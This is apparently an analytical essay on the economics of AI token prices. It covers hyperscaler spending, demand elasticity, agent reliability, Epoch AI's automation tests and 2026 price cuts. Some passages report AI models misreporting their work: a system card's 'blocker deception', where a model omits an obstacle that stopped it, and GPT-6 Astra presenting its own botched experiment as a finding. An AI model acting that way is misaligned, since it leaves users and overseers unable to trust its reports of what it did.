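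Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent $560 billion on capital investment in the first three quarters of 2026, by Dubach's count. Goldman Sachs expects the largest American cloud companies to spend $800 billion over the whole year and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Phillips.

To estimate roughly how much income that requires, suppose three-quarters of the money buys chips and other equipment that last five years. Replacing the 2026 equipment then costs $120 billion a year, and replacing the 2027 equipment costs another $165 billion, before interest, electricity and staff. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, after growing 13.6-fold. This comparison overstates the gap, because hyperscalers also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and because Anthropic is only one seller of tokens. Still, it explains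 why investors care so much about whether growth continues.

An elasticity of 1 would be especially bad for owners of data centres. Suppose that customers spend $100 billion a year on tokens whatever the price, and that suppliers double their computing capacity. To sell all the extra tokens, the suppliers have to halve the price. They still take in $100 billion but have twice as many chips, so each chip earns half as much. New data centres would take income from existing ones, and total revenue could grow only if something other than price raised demand, such as better models or more firms learning to use them. The newsletter writer divergentcompute makes a related point in *Jevons or DWDM?*: companies repay debt in dollars, so a rising token count doesn't help them repay it.

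The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned about the borrowing behind AI investment. The Bank said this investment has supported global growth, but its financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

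The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Some of these commitments are leases and guarantees to separate companies that build the data centres, so outsiders struggle to judge whether the hyperscalers could meet them. Telecom companies owed about $650 billion during the fibre bust, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Many of them had little other income, but most hyperscalers have large profits from older businesses.

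The Bank said that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue, and that those expectations had already swung repeatedly since July. It did not forecast that revenue would stall. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, although prices then partly recovered. Phillips attributes the autumn's moves partly to falling token prices, but also to higher borrowing costs and political opposition to data centres. The fall in shares is therefore only weak evidence about demand for tokens.

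Rents for AI chips rose in 2026, an important difference from fibre, where bandwidth prices collapsed because so much capacity stood idle. Computing is still scarce. For now, this mainly hurts companies that rent chips and sell tokens, since they pay more for the chips and receive less for the tokens.

### Does the best work keep its price?

Optimists can answer that only old abilities are getting cheap. Tunguz's closest parallel is computer processors, where ordinary chips fell in price while each leading generation brought in more money. Model prices show a similar split. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations, according to *There's not enough AI*. The best models also use more tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting wrote 218 million output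 tokens on one set of benchmarks, almost three times as many as the median model, and cost about $10 per task.

Dubach accepts much of this and thinks that spending has followed frontier models so far. Open-weight models account for 19 per cent of the tokens that large companies use but only 4 per cent of the spending, so tokens from other models cost on average more than five times as much. If open-weight models doubled their share of tokens at the same prices, companies would spend nearly a fifth less for the same number of tokens.

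Customers moved in that direction in late summer. Fortune, citing Ramp's data, reported that frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. The top 1 per cent of spenders, who provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. If those customers' headcounts held steady, that cut alone would lower the two companies' business revenue by almost 8 per cent.

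Anthropic's stock-market filing shows spending growing. Tunguz reports net revenue retention of 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Both sets of figures can be right, because the filing covers the months up to June and Ramp's decline came later, after July's price cuts. For spending to keep growing, the best models also have to keep improving. Today's best model will be next year's cheap one, and its successor will sell at a high price only if enough customers have work that the cheap one can't do.

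Dubach thinks AI companies will have to win money that customers now spend on labour. The bank in the example has $2 million for AI contract review, but it may spend far more on the lawyers who read contracts. Many sellers are therefore trying outcome pricing, in which the customer pays for a finished result, such as a reviewed contract, instead of for tokens. A seller could then keep its price steady as its token costs fell, but rivals can buy the same cheap tokens and will undercut it if they can match the quality of its results.

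## The view that price is not what holds agents back

Some researchers think the token price has little to do with how fast agents spread, whereas supporters of the Jevons argument and the investors who doubt it both focus on how customers respond to that price. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A company has to find work that an agent does reliably, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise jobs around it, and cheaper tokens do little to speed this up.

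Kapoor and colleagues compare organisational change with progress in AI capabilities, not with token prices. But their argument also applies to prices, because a price cut, like a better model, changes what sellers offer without changing the buyer's organisation.

### From invention to adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe four stages in its development and spread. Researchers invent new methods and more capable models. Developers turn these into products that a hospital or a bank can use. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, firms, professions and laws adapt, which is when most of the benefit arrives. Each stage moves at its own pace, so rapid progress in the early stages doesn't speed up the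 later ones.

Supporters of this view cite the electric motor as their main precedent. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for a motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories with layouts suited to electric power, reorganised the work and trained their staff.

Safety also slows the later stages. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. A lower price per prediction would not have made the tool worth using.

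Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek argue in *The Headless Firm* that most business processes, including their exceptions, exist only in people's memories and in the sequence of screens they click through. Somebody has to work out what such a process is before an agent can take it over.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If finding a candidate takes three years and testing it takes seven, agents that found one overnight would shorten the whole process by only 30 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently, and they criticise defending existing institutions for their own sake.

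The drug example also shows that slow adaptation could delay the benefits of AI without limiting the number of agents firms run. A laboratory could put thousands of agents to work finding candidates while the queue for trials grew longer.

The view also does not depend on AI progress slowing. Many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that readers who accepted their thesis for that reason might have misunderstood it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, but such rapid progress is not evidence against the view. A better test is whether firms hand over work soon after a model becomes able to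 do it.

### When tokens are a small part of the bill

Demand for tokens is what economists call a derived demand, meaning that it comes from demand for what the tokens help to produce.

Suppose an agent reconciles a company's supplier accounts. Each attempt costs $10 in tokens, and a bookkeeper spends $15 worth of time checking it. The bookkeeper accepts 60 per cent of attempts, and the firm throws the rest away and tries again. An accepted task therefore costs $25 divided by 0.6, or $41.67. If token prices fall by 90 per cent, an attempt costs $16 and an accepted task costs $26.67, which is only 36 per cent less than before.

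If demand for reconciled accounts has an elasticity of 1.5, the number of tasks nearly doubles. But the firm now pays a tenth as much for the tokens in each task, so its token spending falls by about four-fifths. To keep its token spending unchanged, the firm would have to use about five times as many tokens on each task. The extra tokens would add about $4 to the cost of each attempt, so the firm would use them only if they raised the success rate or shortened the checking.

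The table compares the price cut with other improvements, each applied to the original case.

| Change | Cost of an accepted task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $41.67 | 1 |
| Tokens 90% cheaper | $26.67 | 1.95 times |
| Tokens free | $25.00 | 2.15 times |
| Success rate 90% instead of 60% | $27.78 | 1.84 times |
| Checking takes half as long | $29.17 | 1.71 times |

Once tokens are 90 per cent cheaper, making them free adds very few tasks. Making the agent more reliable at the old price increases the number of tasks nearly as much as the whole price cut does.

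As long as the firm can't replace checking with tokens, a simple formula gives the elasticity of demand for tokens, e:

e = s × d

Here s is the share of a task's cost that goes on tokens, and d is the elasticity of demand for finished tasks. Before the price cut, tokens account for $10 of every $25, so e is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6. Afterwards they account for $1 of every $16, and e is about 0.09. Each price cut reduces the effect of the next, unless tokens were nearly the whole cost to begin with. This helps to explain how demand for a service could respond strongly to its price while demand for tokens barely responds to the token price.

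Even doubling the number of tasks requires nearly twice as many hours of checking. If the firm can't find more bookkeepers, the number of tasks stays the same and the price cut only lowers its bill. Companies that lack experienced reviewers could face this limit for years.

### What a mistake costs

The bookkeeper will also miss some mistakes. As mentioned earlier, *The Headless Firm* counts their expected cost as part of the cost of an agent's action:

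MC = C + E[r × p]

where C is the cost of computing, r is the loss if the action is wrong, p is the probability that it is wrong, and E means the average over possible outcomes. Klein and Wieczorek compare the second part to an insurance premium. Better chips lower C, but r depends on the size of the transaction.

Suppose 1 per cent of accepted tasks contain an undetected mistake. If a mistake costs $100, the expected loss is $1 per task, and the 90 per cent cut in token prices lowers the full cost of a task from $42.67 to $27.67, or by 35 per cent. If a mistake costs $10,000, the full cost falls from $141.67 to $126.67, or by 11 per cent. At $100,000, it falls by 1.4 per cent. With the same elasticity of 1.5, the price cut nearly doubles the number of tasks where a mistake costs $100 and adds about 2 per cent to the number where it costs $100,000.

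Klein and Wieczorek go too far in calling this expected loss a permanent floor under the cost of agents. The loss shrinks in proportion to p, so an agent that made a hundredth as many mistakes would cut it to a hundredth. If a bookkeeper working alone would also get 1 per cent of the accounts wrong, the expected loss is the same and gives the firm no reason to keep the agent out. The firm's choice depends on how the agent's expected loss compares with that of the person it replaces, and on who pays when the agent fails. A firm can hold an employee or an outside accountant responsible, whereas the seller of the tokens may accept no liability.

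Mistakes are harder to catch when a task touches many systems. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, a firm can check some parts of the work with reusable tests, which get cheaper with scale. Other checks compare each system's records with every other system's, so four systems that must agree need six comparisons and eight need 28. Klein and Wieczorek expect agents to do well in work that only reads records or makes changes someone can undo, and to do badly in a bank's central ledger. They have not tested the model on company data, and they founded a business that sells infrastructure for such agents.

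### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to measure how far agents are from replacing its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks involved designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

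Epoch scored the results against a list of what it expects of an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 per cent. They regard this as a failure because a manager would reject or return any work that fell short in this way, and someone would then have to find and fix the faults.

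Some of the faults were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limits so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. More tokens would have saved the experiment and cost little, but the agent didn't recognise that it needed them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's standard for contractors when analysing a data centre.

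If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. A change in token prices could not have caused that rise, because the models had no spending limit. The one task that Epoch has already handed over to AI also suggests that quality mattered more than price. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, even though Fable models are expensive.

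The test is a limited guide to other workplaces. It covers 11 tasks at one research group, and many firms would accept rougher work. Employees also ask questions and revise drafts, which the test didn't allow the models to do. An agent that fails a task alone may still save time for someone working with it.

Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement, such as choosing an informative experiment, and this pattern probably applies elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar gap growing between work whose results are easy to verify and open-ended work. In their experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

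The work of better models may also be harder to check. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A reviewer can spot an invented reference in a minute, but may need an hour to see that a polished report answers the wrong question. In the bookkeeping example, the success rate might rise while each check takes longer.

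### Whether cheap tokens can buy reliability

Supporters of the Jevons argument have a good reply. Cheap tokens also make agents more reliable by making extra attempts and checks affordable, and if AI does the checking, tokens are no longer a small part of the bill.

In the bookkeeping example, suppose a second agent can tell whether an attempt is good enough, at the same token cost as the attempt. The firm repeats the work until an attempt passes, and the bookkeeper checks only that one. At the old prices, an accepted task would cost $48.33 ($33.33 in tokens and $15 for the bookkeeper's check), compared with $41.67 without the second agent. After the 90 per cent price cut, it costs $18.33, so automatic testing becomes worth paying for. The number of tasks rises to 3.4 times its old level instead of doubling, but token spending still falls by about a third.

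Now suppose the second agent is so trustworthy that the bookkeeper checks only one accepted result in ten. A task costs $4.83, the firm runs 25 times as many, and it spends five times as much on tokens as it did originally. The price cut explains only part of that increase, because such an agent would have paid for itself even at the old prices. If the firm had already been using one, the cut alone would have nearly doubled its token spending.

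The earlier formula needs another term to cover this:

e = s × d + (1 − s) × σ

The quantity σ measures how readily firms replace human checking with tokens. It is the percentage rise in tokens used per hour of checking when tokens get 1 per cent cheaper relative to a checker's time. When tokens make up $1 of every $16 spent on a task, a fall in their price raises total spending on them (an elasticity of demand above 1) only if σ is above about 0.97. Whether σ is that high depends almost entirely on whether agents can do the checking.

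They can for some work, such as software, which comes with tests that a program either passes or fails. Kinniment and colleagues find the fastest progress in tasks of that kind. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI sells these models and reported the result itself, and the gain came from a better model, not from extra attempts by the old one. The new model still misses more than a quarter of the marks.

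There is less reason for confidence about open-ended work. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias would review another copy's work poorly, however many times a firm could afford to run it. GPT-6 Astra showed the same weakness when it misread the experiment, drawing the wrong conclusion even though it had all the evidence of its mistake.

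*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of what a large budget can buy. Epoch asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique that would match one in a recent paper they had never seen, a method by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best agent achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The experiment covers only one technique, and inventing a new method is harder than most office work. But the agents fell far short even though they could afford trial and error and could measure their results.

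Agents don't always report their failures either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes "blocker deception", in which a model doesn't mention that an obstacle, such as a missing file, stopped it from doing the work. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, reduced the problem substantially. Until the problem goes away, a firm that relies on what agents say about their work will accept some unfinished tasks as done.

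Outsiders have trouble judging such accounts too. In May 2026, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system for $916. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the case to argue for independent evaluation. Even if the system did cost $916 to build, a company that wanted to depend on it would have to pay much more to find out whether it was safe to use.

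Cheaper tokens can also make agents more reliable by making better models affordable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Fable 5.2, the model that came closest to Epoch's standard, already costs too much for many tasks. For those tasks, price does hold agents back. Suppose the bookkeeping firm could choose a better model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but costs $30 in tokens per attempt. Each accepted task would cost $50, compared with $41.67 for the less reliable model, so the firm would not switch. If token prices for both models fell by 90 per cent, an accepted task would cost $20 with the better model and $26.67 with the other. The firm would then switch, and its success rate would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. But the newest models rarely get such steep price cuts, so the firm might have to wait a year or more.

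## Which price has fallen: the token, the capability or the finished task

Estimates of how far AI prices have fallen range from about 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. They cover different periods, but they differ mostly because they measure different things: the list price of a token, the average price customers pay, the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of ability, or the cost of a finished task.

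Whether the Jevons paradox appears to hold can depend on which price is used. Suppose customers buy five times as many tokens in a year when the cheapest price for a given ability falls 30-fold and the average price they pay stays level. Using the price of ability, the elasticity of demand is about 0.5, well below the threshold of 1 that the paradox requires. But the average price did not fall, so by that measure something else, such as better models, must have caused the growth.

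### The price of a given ability

Demirer and colleagues group models by their score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. They track the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest input price on OpenRouter within each band of scores. In the band that contains GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, this price fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks. The price of matching later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, fell at least as fast.

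*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a much slower decline. In its cheapest class, prices halve every 1.1 years, which is a drop of about 72 per cent in two years. But the study defines its classes by price, so a model leaves its class once its price drops far enough. It lists GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens, in the top class and GPT-4o, at $5, in the middle one, so the trends within each class miss part of the decline. The estimates are also rough, because they rest on 62 hand-collected prices and the fitted curve explains only 19 per cent of the variation in the cheapest class and 3 per cent in the top one.

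Few customers have saved close to a thousandfold. Benchmark scores leave out some of what buyers value. At the same score, open-weight models cost 87 to 90 per cent less than closed ones, yet they carried only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. To explain why buyers pay more for closed models, Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmark index misses real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy and customer support. The fixed-capability price also does not account for how many tokens a model uses. If a newer model's tokens are 1,000 times cheaper but it needs ten times as many to reach the same score, the saving is a hundredfold.

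Most buyers used the progress to get better models. The average prices they paid on OpenRouter for input and for output stayed roughly level through 2025, while the score of the model producing the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year (GPT-4 scored 0.24). Sellers of closed models tended to keep a model's price fixed and release a better one at about the same price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations and open-weight models in 10.5 per cent.

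The a16z chart described earlier also used OpenRouter data, but showed the price per million tokens falling to about a third of its February 2025 level. The two findings may be compatible, because Demirer and colleagues average input and output prices separately and have no data on cache discounts. If agents sent more input for each token of output, or if more of that input was cached, the overall price per token would fall while both of their averages stayed level.

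### List prices in the price war of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the market split into expensive and cheap models. A million output tokens cost $50 on Fable 5 and, after OpenAI's July price cut, $1.20 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Axios observed that customers had recently become more interested in price than in having the best model.

In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, Tunguz (2026) divides the market into three tiers and compares their cost per benchmark task. GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, in the middle tier, reached 96 per cent of the top tier's score at about 40 per cent of the cost. The cheapest tier reached 84 per cent of the score at 1 to 5 per cent of the cost. A firm can therefore save most of its bill by switching to a cheaper tier, unless it needs the last few points of ability.

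The table shows 2026 list prices in dollars per million input and output tokens. The new prices come mainly from the companies' announcements and price lists. The old prices for OpenAI's models are calculated from the new price and the size of each cut.

| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1 and $6 | $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 and $15 | $2 and $12 |
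| 1 September | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 and $10, due to rise to $3 and $15 | $2 and $10 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 (Fable 5) | $10 and $50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 and $25 (Opus 5) | $4 and $20 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 and $50 (Fable 5.1) | $8 and $40 |

Two of the rows show no change but still represent savings. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a promotional price and planned to raise it by half on 1 September. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a statement on the company's pricing page that the increase "will not occur", and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the next model, Sonnet 5.5, at the same $2 and $10. Customers who had budgeted for the increase paid a third less per token than they had planned.

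With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the main prices and cut the price of cached input from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. The 20-call agent from the first section processes 290,000 input tokens, of which 266,000 repeat earlier text, and writes 10,000 output tokens. Anthropic charges 25 per cent above the input price to store new text in the cache. The task therefore cost about $1.07 on Fable 5 and costs 87 cents on Fable 5.1, or 19 per cent less. A longer task repeats more text, so the saving rises to 28 per cent over 40 calls.

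By November, even the most expensive tier had become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices the model at $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less than the lower-scoring Fable 5.1. The same 20-call task costs 69 cents on Fable 5.2, about a third less than on Fable 5. If such cuts continue, a firm that can't yet afford a more reliable agent might wait months instead of a year.

Not all prices fell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported in October that Google planned to raise the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20 on 1 December, the same as Opus 5.5. Sellers can win customers with a low launch price and then raise it, although Anthropic's retreat with Sonnet 5 suggests that competition makes this difficult.

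### The average price that businesses pay

List prices are a poor guide to what customers pay overall, because customers can change models. Two indexes track the blended price. Phillips reports that Silicon Data's index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 and had dropped below $1 by late October. Ramp's index peaked at $1.22 in late February and fell 48 per cent, to about 63 cents.

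Silicon Data's index captures customers' shift towards cheaper models across the market. Steve Hou, the company's head of research, credits part of the decline to routing. Ramp's index counts only what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Work that moves to a Chinese open-weight model drops out of the index, so that model's lower price can't reduce the average. Yet Ramp's index also fell by almost half. Lower list prices, more cached text and a move towards the two companies' own cheaper models must account for most of that decline.

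Neither index measures what a piece of work costs. If agents send ten times as much cached text to do the same job, the average price per token falls and the bill rises.

### The bill for a finished task

The cost per task that sellers and testers quote usually covers only tokens, not human checking. A newer model can use enough extra tokens to cancel out a cut in the token price.

In November 2025, Anthropic priced Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the price of Opus 4.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) found that it used 60 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.1 to complete the Intelligence Index tests, 48 million against 30 million. If the mix of tokens stayed similar, the cost of running the tests fell by a little under half, while the price per token fell by two-thirds.

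Other launches saved customers less. Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) measured a saving of only 20 per cent on a benchmark of office work, $17.79 per task against $22.30. This implies that Opus 5 used about 60 per cent more tokens, again assuming a similar mix. At full price, Sonnet 5 would have been 40 per cent cheaper per token than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) calculated that it would have cost more per task.

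Sometimes the bill rises because the seller changes how its models split text into tokens. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 and later models use a new tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, and that it may produce up to 35 per cent more tokens from the same text. A set of documents that used to make a million input tokens cost $5 to process with Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7 it could make 1.35 million and cost $6.75, at an unchanged price per token. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* puts the rise in cost per task between the two models at 30 to 40 per cent, about what the tokenizer alone could cause. (Anthropic says the new tokenizer also helps the models perform better.)

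The change also complicates comparisons of how much work models do per task. Sonnet 5 used about 40 per cent more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. If it uses the new tokenizer, and if that adds about 30 per cent to token counts, as AllMind quotes Anthropic as saying, Sonnet 5 produced only about 8 per cent more text. Token counts from before and after the change aren't comparable, and some of the growth in reported usage comes from the new tokenizer.

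#### Opus 5.5 and the 40 per cent claim

The best-known figure for cost per task comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, Opus 5.5 lowered customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes this as an estimate for typical work billed by token. It attributes the saving to a 20 per cent lower price for input and output tokens, a 60 per cent lower price for cached input, and the model's use of fewer tokens per task.

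The 20-call agent costs 53 cents with Opus 5 and 37 cents with Opus 5.5 if both use the same tokens, so lower prices alone save 30 per cent. To save 40 per cent, Opus 5.5 would also have to use about 14 per cent fewer tokens. An agent that repeats less text gets a smaller discount, so it would need a larger drop in token use to reach 40 per cent.

Whether the model uses fewer tokens depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium for this release. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched the best score of Opus 5 for a little over a fifth of the cost. At maximum effort it used about 119,000 tokens per task, against 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run. It also scored higher at that setting, so both results are improvements in what a dollar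 buys. But a customer who turns the effort up to get the best work will not see the 40 per cent saving.

The firm's full cost falls by even less. For the bookkeeping firm in the previous section, a 40 per cent cut in the token bill lowers the cost of an accepted task from $41.67 to $35, or by 16 per cent.

Customers who can move down to a cheap model save much more. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* reports OpenAI's claim that Luna beats Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99 per cent lower cost per task. This is only one benchmark, chosen by the seller, and Luna's low score on some other kind of work could easily matter more to a given firm. The argument that new tasks will cross the threshold is strongest where the result does carry over, because the firm's cost per task then falls almost a hundredfold at once.

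### Why chip rents rose while token prices fell

Leaving aside staff and other overheads, the cost of a token is the hourly rent of a chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and produces 4 million tokens in that time, each million costs $1. If the rent rises to $5 but better software lets the chip produce 10 million, each million costs 50 cents. Token prices can therefore fall while rents rise, as long as tokens per chip grow faster than rents.

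The same efficiency can push chip rents up. Suppose the seller at first charges $1.50 per million tokens and takes in $6 an hour from the chip. Competition then forces the price down to 80 cents, but the chip now produces 10 million tokens an hour and customers buy them all, so it brings in $8 an hour. Companies will bid more to rent the chip, even though the token price has fallen by nearly half. If customers had not wanted the extra tokens, chips would have stood idle and rents would have fallen, as bandwidth prices did after the fibre boom.

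Rents also depend on chip supply and on demand for uses other than selling tokens, such as training new models. Memory became scarce in 2026. Tunguz wrote in early August that the price of one generation of the fast memory used in AI chips had risen 20 per cent, and that forecasters expected the next generation to double in price. Short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 chip were still flat then. By the end of November, Phillips was reporting that rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions over the year.

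Anthropic, at least, does not fit Phillips's conclusion that the industry's costs are increasingly "underwater", meaning higher than what customers pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its adjusted operating margin at 11 per cent in the third quarter, in the middle of the price war. Rising rents take time to reach companies with long contracts, so its margin may still shrink. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these could squeeze its margins if customers leave. A company that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them has good reason to sell tokens cheaply when demand is weak, because even a low price brings in some revenue.

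### Efficiency, margins and cheaper models

OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to efficiency. Besides the 20 per cent saving in serving costs mentioned earlier, its forum post *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* reports that token generation became more than 15 per cent more efficient. Together these gains would cut the cost of a token by about 30 per cent, far less than the 80 per cent cut in Luna's price. If they were the only gains, OpenAI would cover its costs only if serving Luna had originally cost less than 29 per cent of its original price.

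OpenAI may have found further savings that it did not itemise, since it describes making "every layer" more efficient. But it cut Terra's price by only 20 per cent and did not change Sol's. If the gains applied to all three models, OpenAI chose the size of each cut for commercial reasons. It made the largest cut to the model that competes most directly with cheap Chinese models. Tunguz left open two explanations, a push for market share and a breakthrough in costs.

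A large margin would have made such a cut affordable. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo gives a margin of 85 per cent for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. If that is what Anthropic earns on serving customers, before paying for training and staff, a dollar's worth of tokens costs it 15 cents to produce, and prices could fall a long way without any new efficiency. Its other costs take up most of that room, leaving a margin of 11 per cent.

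Over a longer period, efficiency probably explains more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes almost all of the decline in cost to software and model design and almost none to better chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing about 18-fold. But the study attributes to software whatever its measured inputs leave unexplained, so that share could include falling profit margins. Its best example of a high margin is the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI sold for $15 per million input tokens until DeepSeek offered R1 for 55 cents. Unless DeepSeek was selling at a heavy loss, most of o1's price had little to do with the cost of running it.

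The shift to cheaper models accounts for another part of the recent fall in average prices, though no published index separates it from the rest. Cuts like those on Opus 5.5 could halve an average price alone only if cached text made up most of the bill, so some customers must also have moved to cheaper models or cached more of their input. Both changes lower the average price without any seller cutting a price. A study that divides the growth in tokens by the fall in an index therefore counts part of customers' response to price cuts as part of the cuts themselves.

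## What price cuts and price differences show about demand

Average prices depend on which models customers choose as well as what sellers charge, so a proper estimate of the elasticity of demand requires one price to change while everything else stays the same. That seldom happens with AI models, because sellers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. Researchers have therefore looked for unusual cases, such as a short sale or companies that charge different prices for the same model.

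Almost all the evidence comes from OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Most of these customers build apps and agents. The evidence includes few large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably respond to prices more slowly.

### The same model at different prices

Demirer and colleagues used the different prices that hosts charge for the same open-weight model. Each of their 32,539 observations covers one seller, one open-weight model and one day in 2025. They estimated an equation of this form:

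log Q = −e × log P + effects of speed, delay and context length + fixed effects

Q is the number of tokens sold and P is the price of input tokens. Both are in logarithms, so e is the price elasticity of demand. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each group of observations, such as those from the same day. It removes whatever the observations in a group have in common, so the estimate of e uses only the differences that remain.

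| Fixed effects | What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day | All models and sellers on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Each day and each model | Different prices for the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each day, and each seller of each model | A seller's price changes relative to its rivals for the same model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. (The same problem affects *State of AI*, which bases its finding of inelastic demand partly on heavy use of expensive models such as Claude Sonnet.) Comparing sellers of the same model removes this difference in quality and doubles the estimate.

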